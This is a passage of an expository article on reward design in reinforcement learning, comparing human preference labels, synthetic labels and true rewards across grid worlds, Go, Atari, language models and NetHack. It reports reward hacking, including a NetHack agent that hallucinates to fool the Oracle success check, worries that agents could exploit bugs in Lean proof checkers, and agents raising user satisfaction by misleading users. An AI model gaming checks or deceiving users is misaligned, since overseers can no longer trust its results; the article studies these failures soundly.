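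Knox and colleagues tested whether the benefit remains when the reward model only approximates the advantage. They generated 100 small grid worlds of 15 to 150 cells and trained agents for 1,600 attempts in each world with Q-learning, the simpler method that DQN builds on. Agents learned faster from the fitted reward than from the true one, and faster still from the exact advantage. Both differences were far too large to be due to chance.

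A program, not a person, generated the preferences in this test. It knew the best policy and always chose the clip with less regret. Each fit used 100,000 of these noiseless comparisons, although even the largest world had only 600 combinations of cell and move. The 2017 contractors made mistakes and supplied far fewer labels for Atari games, which have vastly more situations. The researchers had also tuned Q-learning on ten of the fitted rewards and not on the true ones, which biases the comparison towards the fitted rewards. The result confirms that a fitted reward can be well shaped if the judge knows the task perfectly, but it doesn't show how much of this benefit would remain with human judges.

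There is some evidence that human feedback also had this effect in 2017. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, observe that the reward models of Christiano and colleagues responded to future reward, although their formula assumed that people consider only the reward within a clip.

If people judged exactly by regret, reinforcement learning would hardly be necessary. In each state, an agent could take the action with the highest fitted value, because that action has the highest advantage. Knox and colleagues recommend this over treating the fitted function as a reward, which wastes computation and practice in the environment.

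### What people have to know

The argument doesn't require judges to know V*, which nobody could compute by watching a two-second clip of a robot. Marklund and Van Roy proved that the advantage over any policy, not just the best one, ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward does. This is a case of the 1999 theorem, with that policy's values as the potential. A judge can therefore imagine how an ordinary player would continue from the end of the clip. The labels will then show which actions improve on ordinary play, though not necessarily which action is best, and they won't rank a bad policy above a good one.

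The judge does have to be right about how the environment works. Marklund and Van Roy describe a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person who wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, prefers clips in which it moves left. The reward model learns to reward moving left at the edge, and an agent trained on it keeps pushing against the wall. A genuine potential couldn't cause this, however inaccurate it was, because it would subtract the mistaken bonus as soon as the next state turned out to be no better. The mistaken labels have the same effect as a bonus that is never subtracted.

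Their remedy is to fit two functions to the choices, one for what the person wants and one for what the person expects to follow from the last state of a clip. In simulation, they recovered the same goal from two judges, only one of whom believed that the grid wrapped around. But the recovered reward was just the goal itself, 1 for the goal state and 0 elsewhere, so the method removes the early rewards that made human feedback attractive along with the wrong beliefs. An engineer could restore early rewards by using the second function as a potential, and by the 1999 theorem a wrong belief would then only slow learning.

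People also have to judge how much the situation improves during a clip, not just how good it is at the end. Suppose contractors preferred clips that end near the corridor's exit, and the reward model therefore rewarded the agent with the value of each state it entered. The agent could then earn 0.9 and 1 in turn for ever by walking back and forth between states 2 and 3, while leaving would earn it nothing more. This is the same problem as with the circling bicycle. The 2017 instruction to ignore how the agent got into its situation encourages people to judge improvement instead.

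### Errors around loops and endings

Even perfect labels don't determine the reward's zero point, so the fitted reward may be too high or too low by the same constant at every step. This is harmless in a task of fixed length, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. But if the agent can decide when to finish, the constant can reverse the goal.

If we add 0.2 to every shaped reward in the corridor, stepping right in state 3 earns 0.2 and ends the attempt. Stepping left earns 0.01, and the step back to state 3 earns 0.2, so the agent can collect 0.21 on every round trip. Even with discounting, going back and forth forever is worth 1.0, five times as much as leaving. A constant that is too low instead penalizes every step, so in the delivery game the van might do better to drive into the nearest sheep than to make the long trip to its destination.

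Knox and colleagues examined such errors in 1,080 runs on very small grids, comparing agents that treated the fitted function as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest fitted value. The two kinds of agent did equally well in all but 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the highest total reward from any loop was above or below zero, and whether the best policy was to finish or to keep going.

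They reduced the problem by adding clips that continue after the end of an attempt, with a reward of zero for every further step. This gives the reward model a fixed reference point, and in 30 test worlds it moved the highest fitted reward in each state closer to zero, though not all the way. Christiano and colleagues had avoided most of the difficulty by removing early endings from their tasks, but an agent that can choose when to stop doesn't have that protection.

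## The case for the true reward: human judgement sets a ceiling

People who judge clips by regret pass on their own estimate of what each action is worth, including any mistakes in it.

Suppose a Go program can choose between two moves. Move A wins 60% of games from the current position and move B wins 55%, but the expert who compares them believes that A wins only 50%. A reward model fitted to the expert's choices gives B the higher reward, so the program learns to play B. More training on this reward won't change that, because the reward doesn't depend on who wins. The program could learn from the expert's labels without playing any games to compare the moves, whereas training on wins and losses requires many. But after about 800 games with each move, there is a 98% chance that A will have won more.

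### Prejudged and grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton (2025), both leading researchers in reinforcement learning, apply this argument to AI in general in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Sutton had argued in 2019 that the biggest advances in AI come from machines that improve themselves with massive computing power and little built-in knowledge (The Decoder, *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*).

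In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton criticise what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether an action is good without measuring its consequences. They write that this usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the agent can't discover better strategies that the rater undervalues. They suggest that an agent trained on the reasoning of experts from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of experts from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton argue that agents must do the same.

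The alternative is a grounded reward, which comes from the environment and measures an action's effects. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A language tutor's reward could be the pupil's exam results.

People can also give grounded rewards. Someone who eats a cake and calls it tasty is reporting a consequence, while an expert who only reads the recipe is prejudging it. The contractors in 2017 did both, because they saw what happened during a clip but had to guess what would follow. The trainers in the Bowling experiment mostly reported consequences, since they tended to wait until the pins had fallen. The argument is therefore strongest against early rewards for progress, which are the main attraction of human feedback.

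Silver and Sutton still want users to set the goal. A user might ask for help with learning Spanish, and a neural network would turn that request into a reward based on exam results. The agent would optimise this reward, while a slower process would use the user's reports of satisfaction to adjust which signals the reward is based on. A small amount of human feedback could therefore direct a large amount of learning. Singh, Lewis and Barto's search for the best reward for their simulated animal had the same two levels, but its measure of success was fitness instead of user satisfaction.

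### Karpathy's thought experiment

DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a world champion at Go, learned partly by playing against itself and favouring the moves that won. In *RLHF is just barely RL*, Karpathy (2024) asked what would have happened if its designers had used human preferences instead. They would have shown people pairs of board positions and asked which they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, they would have fitted a reward model to these impressions, which Karpathy calls a "vibe check", and trained the program to reach positions that scored highly under that model.

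Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, predicts two failures. First, people's impressions could be misleading, because a position they like is not necessarily one that leads to a win. Second, the program would soon reach positions that are unlike any people had compared and that the reward model scores very highly by chance. Karpathy considers the second problem much worse and says it also occurs in language models. With too much training, a model may start to answer many prompts with "The the the the the the", because the reward model happens to rate this as excellent. Developers can add such answers to the labelled data, but further training produces others, so they have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

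Human judgement is to blame only for the misleading impressions, since a reward model fitted to synthetic labels could also give absurd scores to positions unlike its training data. Using a neural network to score positions is not itself the problem. AlphaGo used one too, trained to predict the winners of games that the program had played against itself. Later versions repeated this process as the program improved, so an overrated position would lead to lost games, and training on those losses would correct its score.

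Karpathy nevertheless thinks that preference training improves chatbots. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but can pick the best of several, and jokes and summaries are hard to score objectively. He wrote in August 2024 that nobody had yet convincingly trained a language model on actual rewards in an open domain at scale. Rule-based rewards have since become a standard way to train reasoning models.

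### AlphaGo Zero and its predecessors

Karpathy's experiment is imaginary, but DeepMind has compared Go programs that started from human games with one that did not. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used a network that first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, given only the rules.

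For any position, AlphaGo Zero's network produces a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of who will win, where +1 is a certain win and −1 a certain loss. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. This search produces a second set of move probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves than the network would choose alone. Once the game is over, its result z is known to be +1 or −1, and training lowers the following loss for each position:

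loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first term is smallest when the estimate matches the result, and the second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The full formula also has a small penalty on large weights. The improved network then guides a better search, which gives it better targets in the next round.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days then beat AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, by 89 games to 11. The table gives each program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

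| Program | Starting point | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | Random play | 5,185 |

The 100–0 result overstates the harm of starting from human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the design each added about 600 Elo points. Together, these changes could account for most of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero.

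AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison for AlphaGo Zero because the two had the same network design and learning algorithm. But Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board and fast simulated games, which Zero did not use, so the 89–11 result doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. Master's record shows that a program that starts by learning from human games can still exceed human level if it then trains on wins.

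A cleaner comparison used two networks of the same design. One learned only from human games and correctly predicted 60% of expert moves, a record at the time. The other, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself. It played worse at first and was worse at predicting human moves, but it was beating the first network within 24 hours. It rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals commonly play, and later played previously unknown variations more often. An expert asked to compare a familiar sequence with a new one might well have chosen the familiar one, and an agent trained on that choice would have learned to avoid the new one.

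These results concern the imitation of human moves, not preference labels. A program that only imitates experts learns to play the moves they would play, whereas human judges can prefer moves they would never have thought of. Most of the Bowling agents, for instance, outplayed their trainers. With preference labels, the ceiling depends on the best play a judge can recognise, which may be well above the best the judge can produce, though AlphaGo Zero's victories don't show by how much.

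### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematics offers a clearer example of a verdict that doesn't depend on taste. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Anthropic's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

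The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from the ones before. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this check a far more stringent test than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. One checker took just over three minutes, according to Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

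The proof also has a written version, but it runs to more than 250,000 pages, and the Chinese news site ScienceNet reports in *AI Conquers the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it is unpublished because of its length. No rater could compare two drafts of such a proof by reading them, but a proof checker can check whether each is valid, regardless of how elegant the argument is.

People still decided what would count as success. Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. The checkers can also contain errors. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a series of bugs found in Lean checkers during 2026 and a worry that AI agents might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked, but still wrote a checker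 with a proof that it never accepts a false statement.

This example concerns the checker and isn't evidence of how Anthropic trained Claude. Silver and Sutton point to DeepMind's AlphaProof as a system that did learn from such a checker. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

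### What Go provides that other tasks may not

Critics can reply that Go is unusually well suited to training on the true reward. Its rules determine an exact result with almost no computation, and a program can play millions of games in simulation. Karpathy calls this reward "impossible to game". Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind never progressed from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones with seemingly ill-defined rewards.

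Go also allows self-play, which largely solves the problem of sparse reward. The result arrives only at the end of a game that may last hundreds of moves, and a beginner who always faced a champion would lose every time and learn almost nothing. A program playing a copy of itself wins about half its games at any level, even when it plays at random. As Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero*, the games improve along with the player. Search also helps by giving the network a target at every move. Together, self-play and search provide much of the guidance that early human rewards seem to have provided on Enduro. An agent with no opponent and no exact simulator may still need somebody to reward its progress.

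Human judgement sets a ceiling only when it replaces the true reward. If the mistaken Go expert's estimates served only as a potential, in the sense of the 1999 theorem, they could delay the discovery of move A but not prevent it.

Byrnes raises a different objection in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, which is that nobody yet knows how to choose a grounded reward that would be safe to give to a powerful agent. Silver and Sutton expect people to correct a bad reward by trial and error. They argue that if an agent were maximising paperclip production, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources, though they admit perfect alignment is not guaranteed. This remedy depends on honest feedback, and an agent can raise a user's reported satisfaction by misleading the user as well as by helping.

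Byrnes's objection concerns future systems in which reinforcement learning has a much more central role, not the faults of current models. Silver and Sutton have the same future systems in mind. In a comment on the post, Byrnes expects AI companies to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model with ordinary debugging, because feedback can teach a model that lying is bad just as it teaches that a correct answer is good.

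## The case that the form of the signal matters, not the human

On the robot tasks of 2017, training on 1,400 synthetic comparisons slightly outperformed training on the true reward. Human insight can't explain this, because no human made the comparisons. The result suggests that comparisons are easier to learn from than raw scores, whoever makes them.

### What a synthetic label leaves out

The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, limits what synthetic labels can do. Processing data can't add information about the source of the data, so a reward model fitted only to a set of labels contains at most as much information about the true reward as the labels do. Information can be lost both in labeling and in fitting the model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a paper on fine-tuning language models, applies the inequality to reward models and adds that the agent's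 own attempts create no new information about what the judge prefers.

An agent with access to the true reward could use it to compute synthetic preference labels, fit a reward model to them and train on that model. It would do exactly as well as an agent that received only the labels. So when synthetic labels produce better results than the true reward, it is because the usual algorithms make poor use of a raw score.

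The inequality covers only information about the true reward. A reward model can also help an agent through properties that don't come from the labels. It is a neural network, which tends to give similar inputs similar scores, and for language tasks it usually starts from a model already trained on a large amount of text.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also proves that training through a reward model produces the same policy as training on the preferences directly, if optimisation is perfect and the reward models can express exactly the same judgements as the policies. Any advantage of using a reward model must therefore come from a condition that fails in practice.

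### Accuracy and reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies one such failure. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy does not measure how far apart the scores are, but reward variance does. It is the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the mean reward, over the answers that the current policy is likely to produce.

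Suppose a language model usually writes one of three equally likely answers to a prompt, and almost never writes a terrible or a brilliant one. The first two rewards in this table rank all five answers correctly, but only the second separates the three likely ones.

| Answer | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Terrible (almost never written) | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Fair | 0.51 | 0.5 |
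| Good | 0.52 | 0.8 |
| Brilliant (almost never written) | 1 | 1 |

The reward variance is about 0.00007 for the first reward and 0.06 for the second. Language models usually learn by policy gradient, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Under the first reward, moving probability from the weak answer to the good one hardly changes the expected reward, so the gradient is almost zero and the policy barely changes.

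Razin and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on training time. Let V be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The time until the expected reward has risen by a given amount is at least

constant × V^(−1/3)

The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward used in training. Its constant depends on the size of the desired increase in reward, the length of the answers, the network and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Earlier work had shown that the slope approaches zero as the variance does. The new part of the proof shows that the slope can't steepen rapidly once training begins, so training can't quickly leave the flat region.

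If a checker gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a pass. For a policy that passes once in 1,000 tries, the variance is about 0.001. If another signal gives 1 for partial success, which the policy achieves on half its tries, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Raised to the power −1/3, the two variances become 10 and 1.6, so the bounds differ by a factor of about six, ignoring constants. If the policy passed once in a million tries, the factor would be 63.

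These figures don't predict training time. The lower bound guarantees that learning is slow when variance is low, but learning can also be slow when variance is high. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm knows the slope exactly, but real algorithms estimate it from samples. If one try in 1,000 passes, a batch of 100 tries contains no pass 90% of the time, and the estimated slope is then zero. Sparse rewards can therefore be much worse in practice than the factor of six suggests.

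Training with a perfectly accurate reward can thus be slow, and Razin and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how slow. They also construct a reward that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly but trains the policy quickly, because it scores one very good answer far above all the others. This second proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. Which reward works best also depends on the policy, since a reward may give clearly different scores to one model's likely answers but similar scores to another's. If a developer merely samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice, so the weakness comes from learning by gradient.

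Potential-based shaping can't fix low variance of this kind. It may help an algorithm credit individual steps, but for a given prompt it adds the same constant to the total reward of every complete answer, so the variance of those totals doesn't change. To raise the variance, a reward model has to change the gaps between the answers' scores. The 1999 theorem doesn't guarantee that such changes preserve the best policy, so a reward model that speeds up learning this way may also change which policy is best.

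### Learned rewards against the reward behind them

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used a published reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward and relabelled a public dataset of paired answers with its scores. They fitted five reward models to these labels. The share of training pairs that came from Pythia's own answers ranged from none to all, and the rest came from the dataset. They also made a sixth reward by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on the same scale, because multiplying a reward by ten multiplies its variance by 100 without separating the answers any better.

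| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% Pythia pairs | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 66% | 73% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 62% | 75% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

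Every learned reward misranked a third or more of the pairs that Pythia wrote, but had a higher variance than the true reward it came from. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on a learned reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. Training on the squeezed reward was much slower than training on the less accurate reward models. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and could fall, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking.

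After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These results come from a handful of rewards, one built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy is weak evidence about reward models in general. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance was also inaccurate, and it produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the true reward.

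The experiment is close to an ideal test of the claim about form, since no human labelled anything and the learned rewards came from the same score that they beat. But its "true reward" was a reward model, a smooth score that stands in for people's preferences. Razin and colleagues did not test a pass/fail checker. Such a checker would typically have much lower variance at the start of training, so by the theory a learned reward could have a larger advantage over it.

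A reward model can also help in ways other than reducing variance. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compared two ways of using the same human preferences about summaries. The first trained a language model directly on the preferences, raising the probability of each preferred summary relative to the rejected one. In the second, the researchers fitted a reward model to the preferences, had the language model write 25 summaries for each prompt, and trained it to favour the summary the reward model scored highest over the one it scored lowest. Both methods used the same loss function and started from the same model. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the directly trained 1.4-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time. With the reward model, this rose to 56.1%. For a model twice the size, the figure rose from 54.9% to 60.8%.

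Reward variance can't explain this gain, because the policy received only the choice between two summaries, not the reward model's scores. The paper's preferred explanation is that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. A modest number of preferences may be enough to learn to recognise good summaries, and the policy then has to search only among the ways of writing that a simple reward model would score highly. If that is right, a reward model should help most on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

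### Known scores recast as comparisons

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, converted a usable score into comparisons for problems such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. Neural networks that propose tours normally learn from each tour's length relative to a baseline, such as the average of several attempts. As a network improves, its tours become almost equally long, so these differences and the resulting updates shrink towards zero.

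Pan and colleagues compared every pair of sampled tours and trained the network to make the shorter one more probable. They used the Bradley-Terry formula without a separate reward model, replacing the total reward with a multiple of each tour's log probability. A tour that is shorter by a metre therefore counts as a winner just as much as one that is shorter by a kilometre. Measuring in miles or adding a constant to every length doesn't change the comparisons either.

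On several existing networks, training converged 1.5 to 2.5 times faster. Two networks needed 80 passes of training to match results that had taken 200. The final solutions were mostly better too. For tours of 100 cities, one network's average excess over the best known length fell from 3.40% to 2.86%, and another's from 0.39% to 0.28%. On tours of 20 cities, the first network's excess rose slightly, from 0.28% to 0.33%.

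One of the networks, Pointerformer, already rescaled its rewards to keep training stable. Comparisons still cut its excess at 100 cities from 0.15% to 0.06%, which suggests they do more than correct the scale. However, Pan and colleagues derived their method from an objective that also rewards variety in the network's choices, and they credit this exploration for part of the speed. The entropy bonus in the 2017 robot experiments was a similar confound, and neither study separates the effects of comparing and exploring.

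In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on 11 MuJoCo tasks, replacing the reward with the difference in reward between two moments of behaviour. This difference measures how much better one moment is than the other, whereas a choice between clips records only which is preferred. The researchers prove that the replacement leaves the best policies unchanged. One version of their algorithm learned more efficiently than an earlier preference-based method on seven tasks and less efficiently on one. They claim an advantage over that method but not over training on the reward directly.

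The form of a signal can evidently hurt performance as well as help it. The earlier method receives one preference signal for a whole episode and spreads it evenly over the steps. Colaço Carr and colleagues varied the number of steps over which they averaged the signal, and in most environments longer averaging led to worse performance. The underlying reward was the same throughout, so the agents did worse only because the signal was coarser.

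Other recent control results show no gain over the true reward. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) fitted reward models to synthetic labels on 12 tasks, including walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. For each task, they started with a small set of comparisons and added up to 60 more, choosing the most informative pairs. Policies trained on the learned rewards did as well as those trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. Coming this close with so few labels is impressive, since each comparison conveys at most one bit of information. But the agents learned from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour and couldn't explore, so the experiments couldn't test whether the learned rewards would help by guiding exploration. The labels were also deliberately noisy, unlike the 2017 oracle's.

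### Rewards for steps and rewards for outcomes

Theory can say how much an agent loses when it receives a single number for a whole attempt instead of one for each step. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, counted the attempts that an agent needs in order to come within ε of the best possible return. Their answer depends on coverability, which measures how well one fixed mixture of situations and actions can cover everything that the available policies might do. If H is the number of steps in an attempt and C the coverability coefficient, which is small when such a mixture covers the policies well, the number of attempts with an outcome reward grows roughly as

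C × H³ / ε²

The bound for learning from the outcome of each attempt is only about H times the bound for learning from per-step rewards, where H is the number of steps in an attempt. Chen and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee for comparisons between whole attempts, even though a comparison contains less information than the two outcomes. So when coverability is favourable, an agent loses little by learning from comparisons instead of numerical rewards.

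They also construct a two-step case in which the loss is enormous. The reward depends on d features of the situation. The number of attempts needed grows as d² with per-step rewards, but exponentially in d with only the outcome. Doubling d quadruples the first number and roughly squares the second.

Nothing in these results favours comparisons over the score. The robots of 2017 had a true reward at every step, and labelling whole clips discarded that detail, which the reward model then had to reconstruct. Chen and colleagues show that when a reward model is fitted separately from the agent's estimates of future return, the agent can get stuck and never gather the experience that would correct the model. But their theory counts the attempts an agent needs, not the difficulty of the computation, and they acknowledge that their main algorithm requires solving a hard optimisation problem. The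 possible advantage of a learned reward is that an ordinary gradient method can use it more easily, which their theory does not address.

### A language model as the judge in NetHack

The best-known case of preferences without human labels beating a game's own score as a training signal comes from NetHack, a text-based game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, collects items and fights monsters. On 10% to 20% of screens, the game displays a short message, such as a report that a door has opened. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had the language model Llama 2 compare pairs of these messages and choose the better one, or neither. They fitted a reward model to its choices with the Bradley-Terry formula and used it to train an agent.

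An agent trained only on Motif's reward, which was learned from Llama 2's preferences, achieved a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. The agent trained on the score hurried down into the dungeon, where new levels and gold bring quick points but the monsters are more dangerous. The agent trained on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and stayed alive longer. In two tasks that gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained on the task reward alone never succeeded, while agents with Motif's reward made substantial progress.

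Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is high for events that tend to lead to success. Opening a door earns no points, but it usually lets the agent go further, and messages about doors were among those Llama 2 ranked highest. They compare the reward to a value function, which is the ideal potential in the 1999 theorem. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) notes that such rewards can also be seen as process feedback, since they depend on events along the way.

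Motif shows that a judge need not be human, but it is weak evidence that only the form of the signal matters. Llama 2 based its choices on what people have written about NetHack and the world, not on the score, so the data-processing inequality doesn't limit what information its labels could add. The results also changed with the judge's knowledge, even though the form of the signal stayed the same. The standard prompt included hints about scoring points, killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. The agent performed well without these hints but scored considerably higher with them. Reward models based on larger versions of Llama 2 also led to more success in reaching the third level.

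The researchers also processed the fitted reward before using it. They set low values to zero and reduced the reward for a message each time it reappeared in the same game, which encouraged the agent to seek variety. Novelty alone doesn't explain the result, because a standard novelty bonus helped little on the score task. But the comparison doesn't count all the play that Motif's agent benefited from. The messages came from ten earlier agents, each trained on the score for a billion steps.

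One task showed how such a reward can go wrong when combined with another. The game rewards the agent for finding a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. An agent trained on both rewards succeeded about 30% of the time, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a yellow mold, eat the corpse and hallucinate until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, which satisfied the program that checks for success. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the episode, notes that earlier algorithms had never uncovered this flaw and warns that better search may expose others. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded Llama 2's instructions without changing their meaning, the agent learned to go down and find the real Oracle.

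Motif's advantage persists with much longer training. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues trained agents for 30 billion steps, and those with Motif's reward still outscored an ordinary agent trained on the score. The best result came from adding Motif's reward to a new algorithm that learns separate policies for separate aims and a controller that switches between them. The new algorithm also beat the ordinary agent when it used no language model and was rewarded only for changes in score and in the character's health. Adding the same health reward to the ordinary agent didn't improve it, probably because a penalty for losing health discourages fighting and exploring. Whether a denser reward helps therefore depends partly on the learner.

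All these comparisons use the game's points, but a higher score doesn't always mean that a player is closer to winning. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) therefore also reports a separate measure of progress, derived from games played by people.

### When the score cannot separate two clips

Human labels did better than the same number of synthetic ones on Ant and Enduro. Each result comes from a single run, but both suggest that the form of the signal doesn't explain everything and that human labels supplied something the score did not.

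In Enduro, the oracle and the contractors both compared clips instead of scoring them, but only the contractors could prefer one clip to another when neither earned points. The oracle could only call these pairs ties. Training on a tie pulls the two clips' predicted rewards together, while training on a contractor's choice pushes them apart and so gives the agent a higher predicted reward to work toward.

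The same difficulty arises with the pass/fail checker. If a policy passes once in 1,000 tries and a program compares random pairs of attempts by their results, 99.8% of the comparisons are ties. Out of 5,500 labels, the number contractors supplied for each Atari game, about 11 would favour one attempt over the other. The reward model might still learn from those few what successful attempts look like and give some credit to failures that resemble them. But relabelling passes and failures can't produce the signal that rewarded partial success on half of all tries. That requires a judge who can recognise partial success, whether a contractor, a programmer who writes a finer score or a language model.

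## Whether people shape rewards well

A person can recognise partial success that the score ignores, but rewarding it in a way that helps the agent is harder. In direct comparisons, human labels have seldom beaten synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues found human labels better than the same number of synthetic labels on two of their fifteen tasks, Ant and Enduro. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues found them better on one of nine games, BeamRider. Both papers tested Enduro and BeamRider, and human labels did better on each game in only one of the two papers.

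### Nine Atari games with a different learner

The contractors in the 2018 experiment had no experience with reinforcement learning. As in 2017, the researchers told them to judge only what they could see happening in the clips. The contractors supplied up to 6,800 labels per game, or about nine hours of work at 750 labels an hour. Every agent in this comparison also began by imitating recordings of an expert player, so the agents differed only in who labelled their clips.

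| Game | Human labels against synthetic labels | Researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Better | Probably reward shaping by the labellers |
| Breakout, Pong | Clearly worse | Labellers put hitting the ball above scoring |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Clearly worse | Labellers punished deaths and made mistakes |
| Enduro, Hero, Private Eye, Qbert, Seaquest | Mostly similar | |

Montezuma's Revenge is an exploration game in which points are very rare. The labellers marked down clips in which the player died, although the game takes no points away for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the player has to hit a moving ball. The labellers preferred clips with hits so strongly that the agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

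Careless labelling explains only part of this. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors to synthetic labels at similar rates, performance dropped only a little in most games, though it dropped a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. The problem in Pong and Breakout was that the labellers consistently taught a goal slightly different from the score.

A coarse judgement can also be harmless. In Qbert, the reward model fitted to human labels missed small differences within a clip, such as whether the player had covered one tile or two. But over 1,000 steps, its total reward tracked the game's score about as well as the total from a model fitted to synthetic labels.

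The win on BeamRider may be due as much to the learning algorithm as to the labellers. Without the expert recordings, the DQN agent scored between 3,000 and 4,000 with synthetic labels, whereas A3C had scored about 10,000 with them in 2017. On Enduro, A3C had done badly with synthetic labels. In both games, human labels beat synthetic ones with the algorithm that made poorer use of the synthetic labels. Each game also had only one run with human labels, so luck could account for some of the difference.

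The researchers also compared agents trained with synthetic labels and expert recordings to agents trained on the true reward. The learned reward led to higher scores in Pong (19 against 11) and Private Eye (52,000 against 42,500), but lower scores in the other seven games, including Seaquest (500 against 12,400). The researchers point out that the labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience, while the true reward covered all of it. Since human labels mostly did no better than synthetic ones, they are unlikely to have beaten the true reward in many of these games.

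### Reward pits

In games that require exploration, human labels created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. The researchers had reason to expect human labels to do best in these games, because a person can encourage the agent to head somewhere promising. The labellers tried to do this by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions.

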